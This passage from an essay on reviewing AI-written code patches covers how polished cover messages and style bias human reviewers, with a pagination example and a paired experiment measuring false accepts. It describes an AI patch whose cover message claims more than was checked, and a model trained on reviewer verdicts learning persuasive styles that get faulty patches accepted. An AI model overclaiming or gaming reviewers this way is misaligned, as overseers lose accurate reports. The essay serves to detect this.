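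Judging what tests and proofs leave unchecked brings back the original problem of grading, which METR's study shows is hard to avoid. The maintainers weren't told who had written a patch, but METR acknowledges that they may have been able to tell from the code's style or by recognising a patch that their project had merged. If they judged code more harshly when it looked machine-written, part of the measured gap comes from how the code looked. The maintainers saw each patch in only one form, so the study can't show whether this happened.

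For some questions, the reviewer should judge presentation. Clear variable names make a program easier to maintain but not more correct, so they should influence a verdict on maintainability but not one on correctness. A reviewer judging maintainability should still ignore how confident a patch's cover message sounds.

Finally, trust can spread from a checked part to an unchecked part. OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof gained credibility from a Lean proof that differs from it in places. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues feared something similar, that a programmer who saw the word "VERIFIED" would stop asking what the program would do outside the limits of its specification. METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, to make up for the missing tests. This may have made them more lenient about correctness, but METR did not test that by varying what it told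 them.

### One patch, with separate verdicts

A developer can limit these effects by keeping the machine's results apart from the human ones. Suppose an AI system submits this repair of the online shop's `page_count` function:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return -(-items // per_page)
```

The cover message reads, "Pagination now works for every shop, and product lists load faster." The code is correct for any shop with products. Python's `//` rounds down, so negating the number before dividing and then negating the result rounds up.

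Before seeing any patch, the team finalizes the tests, lists the questions they don't cover, and names a person to answer each one. The machine checks run first, and a patch that fails them goes back to its author without human review.

The reviewers then work separately. They see the code and the comments that would become part of the project, but not the cover message, the test results or each other's answers. If they received only passing patches, they would know that each one had passed, so the team occasionally includes one that failed. Reviewers may also answer that they can't tell.

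| Question | Who or what answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch pass the four existing tests? | Test software | Yes |
| For 1,000 generated shops with at least one product, do all products fit, with no page to spare? | Property-based test | No failure found |
| How many pages should an empty shop have? | The shop's designer | One, but the patch returns zero |
| Does `items` count only products that customers can see? | A developer, using the live shop | No, it includes hidden products |
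| Could a colleague safely change this line? | Two programmers | One yes, one no |
| Do product lists load faster? | Nobody | Not checked |

The designer's answer settles the goal, so the team can add the test `page_count(0, 10) == 1`. The patch fails this test and needs a small change. A machine can now check this requirement for every new patch.

The answer about hidden products reveals a fault outside `page_count`. If the shop has 31 products and one is hidden, customers see 30, which fit on three pages. The function receives 31 and correctly returns four, so the last page is empty. No test of `page_count` alone could find this, because the function has no information about which products are visible.

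The two programmers disagree about the double negation, and the report should record their disagreement rather than average their opinions. The team may choose to use the longer version from the reference solution or add a comment. The report keeps the claim about loading times but marks it as unchecked, so readers won't assume the tests confirmed it.

A combined score would hide most of this. If the team reported only that the patch had met two of six requirements, nobody could tell whether it had failed a test or reviewers had disagreed about it. METR recorded the reasons for rejection separately from the decisions, so we know that some patches failed on code quality and others on correctness. METR's use of human patches is also worth copying, because a team that occasionally includes patches of known quality can measure how strict and consistent its reviewers are.

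### Measuring the presentation effects that remain

A team can find out how much presentation still influences its reviewers by showing them the same answers in different styles. What the team may change depends on the question.

| Question for the reviewer | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Cover message, comments, variable names | What the program does |
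| Is the code easy to maintain? | Cover message, stated author | Every line of the code, including comments |
| Does the formal statement match the request? | Theorem name, accompanying explanation | The statement and its definitions |

Software should confirm that the two versions are equivalent. If only comments differ, it can remove them and compare the rest. If variables were renamed, it can undo the renaming before comparing. Each reviewer should see only one version of an answer, chosen at random, because someone who sees both will notice what the experiment is testing.

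Suppose a team has 200 patches with known faults that the tests miss. Two reviewers judge each patch. One sees it with a plain cover message and the other sees it with a polished one.

| | Accepted with plain message | Rejected with plain message |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted with polished message** | 40 | 30 |
| **Rejected with polished message** | 14 | 116 |

Reviewers accepted 70 of the faulty patches (35%) with the polished message and 54 (27%) with the plain one. Let $b = 30$ be the number accepted only with the polished message, $c = 14$ the number accepted only with the plain one, and $n = 200$ the number of patches. The estimated effect and its standard error are

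$$\frac{b-c}{n} = 0.08, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.033.$$

The polished message raised false accepts by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14.4. The reviewers disagreed on 44 patches, but much of that is ordinary disagreement between two people. If the message made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly, so the evidence for an effect is the 30 to 14 split.

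The team should repeat the experiment with correct patches. If the polished message raises acceptance of correct and incorrect patches equally, it makes reviewers more lenient without helping them tell the two apart. If it raises acceptance of correct patches much more than of incorrect ones, it probably contains useful information, and hiding it would lead reviewers to accept fewer correct patches.

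An experiment like this can detect only the styles its designers included, and a model trained on reviewers' verdicts may learn others. After each round of training, the team can have the old and new versions of the model write cover messages for the same patches, then compare how often reviewers accept the faulty patches. Since the code is identical, any systematic increase must come from the new messages.
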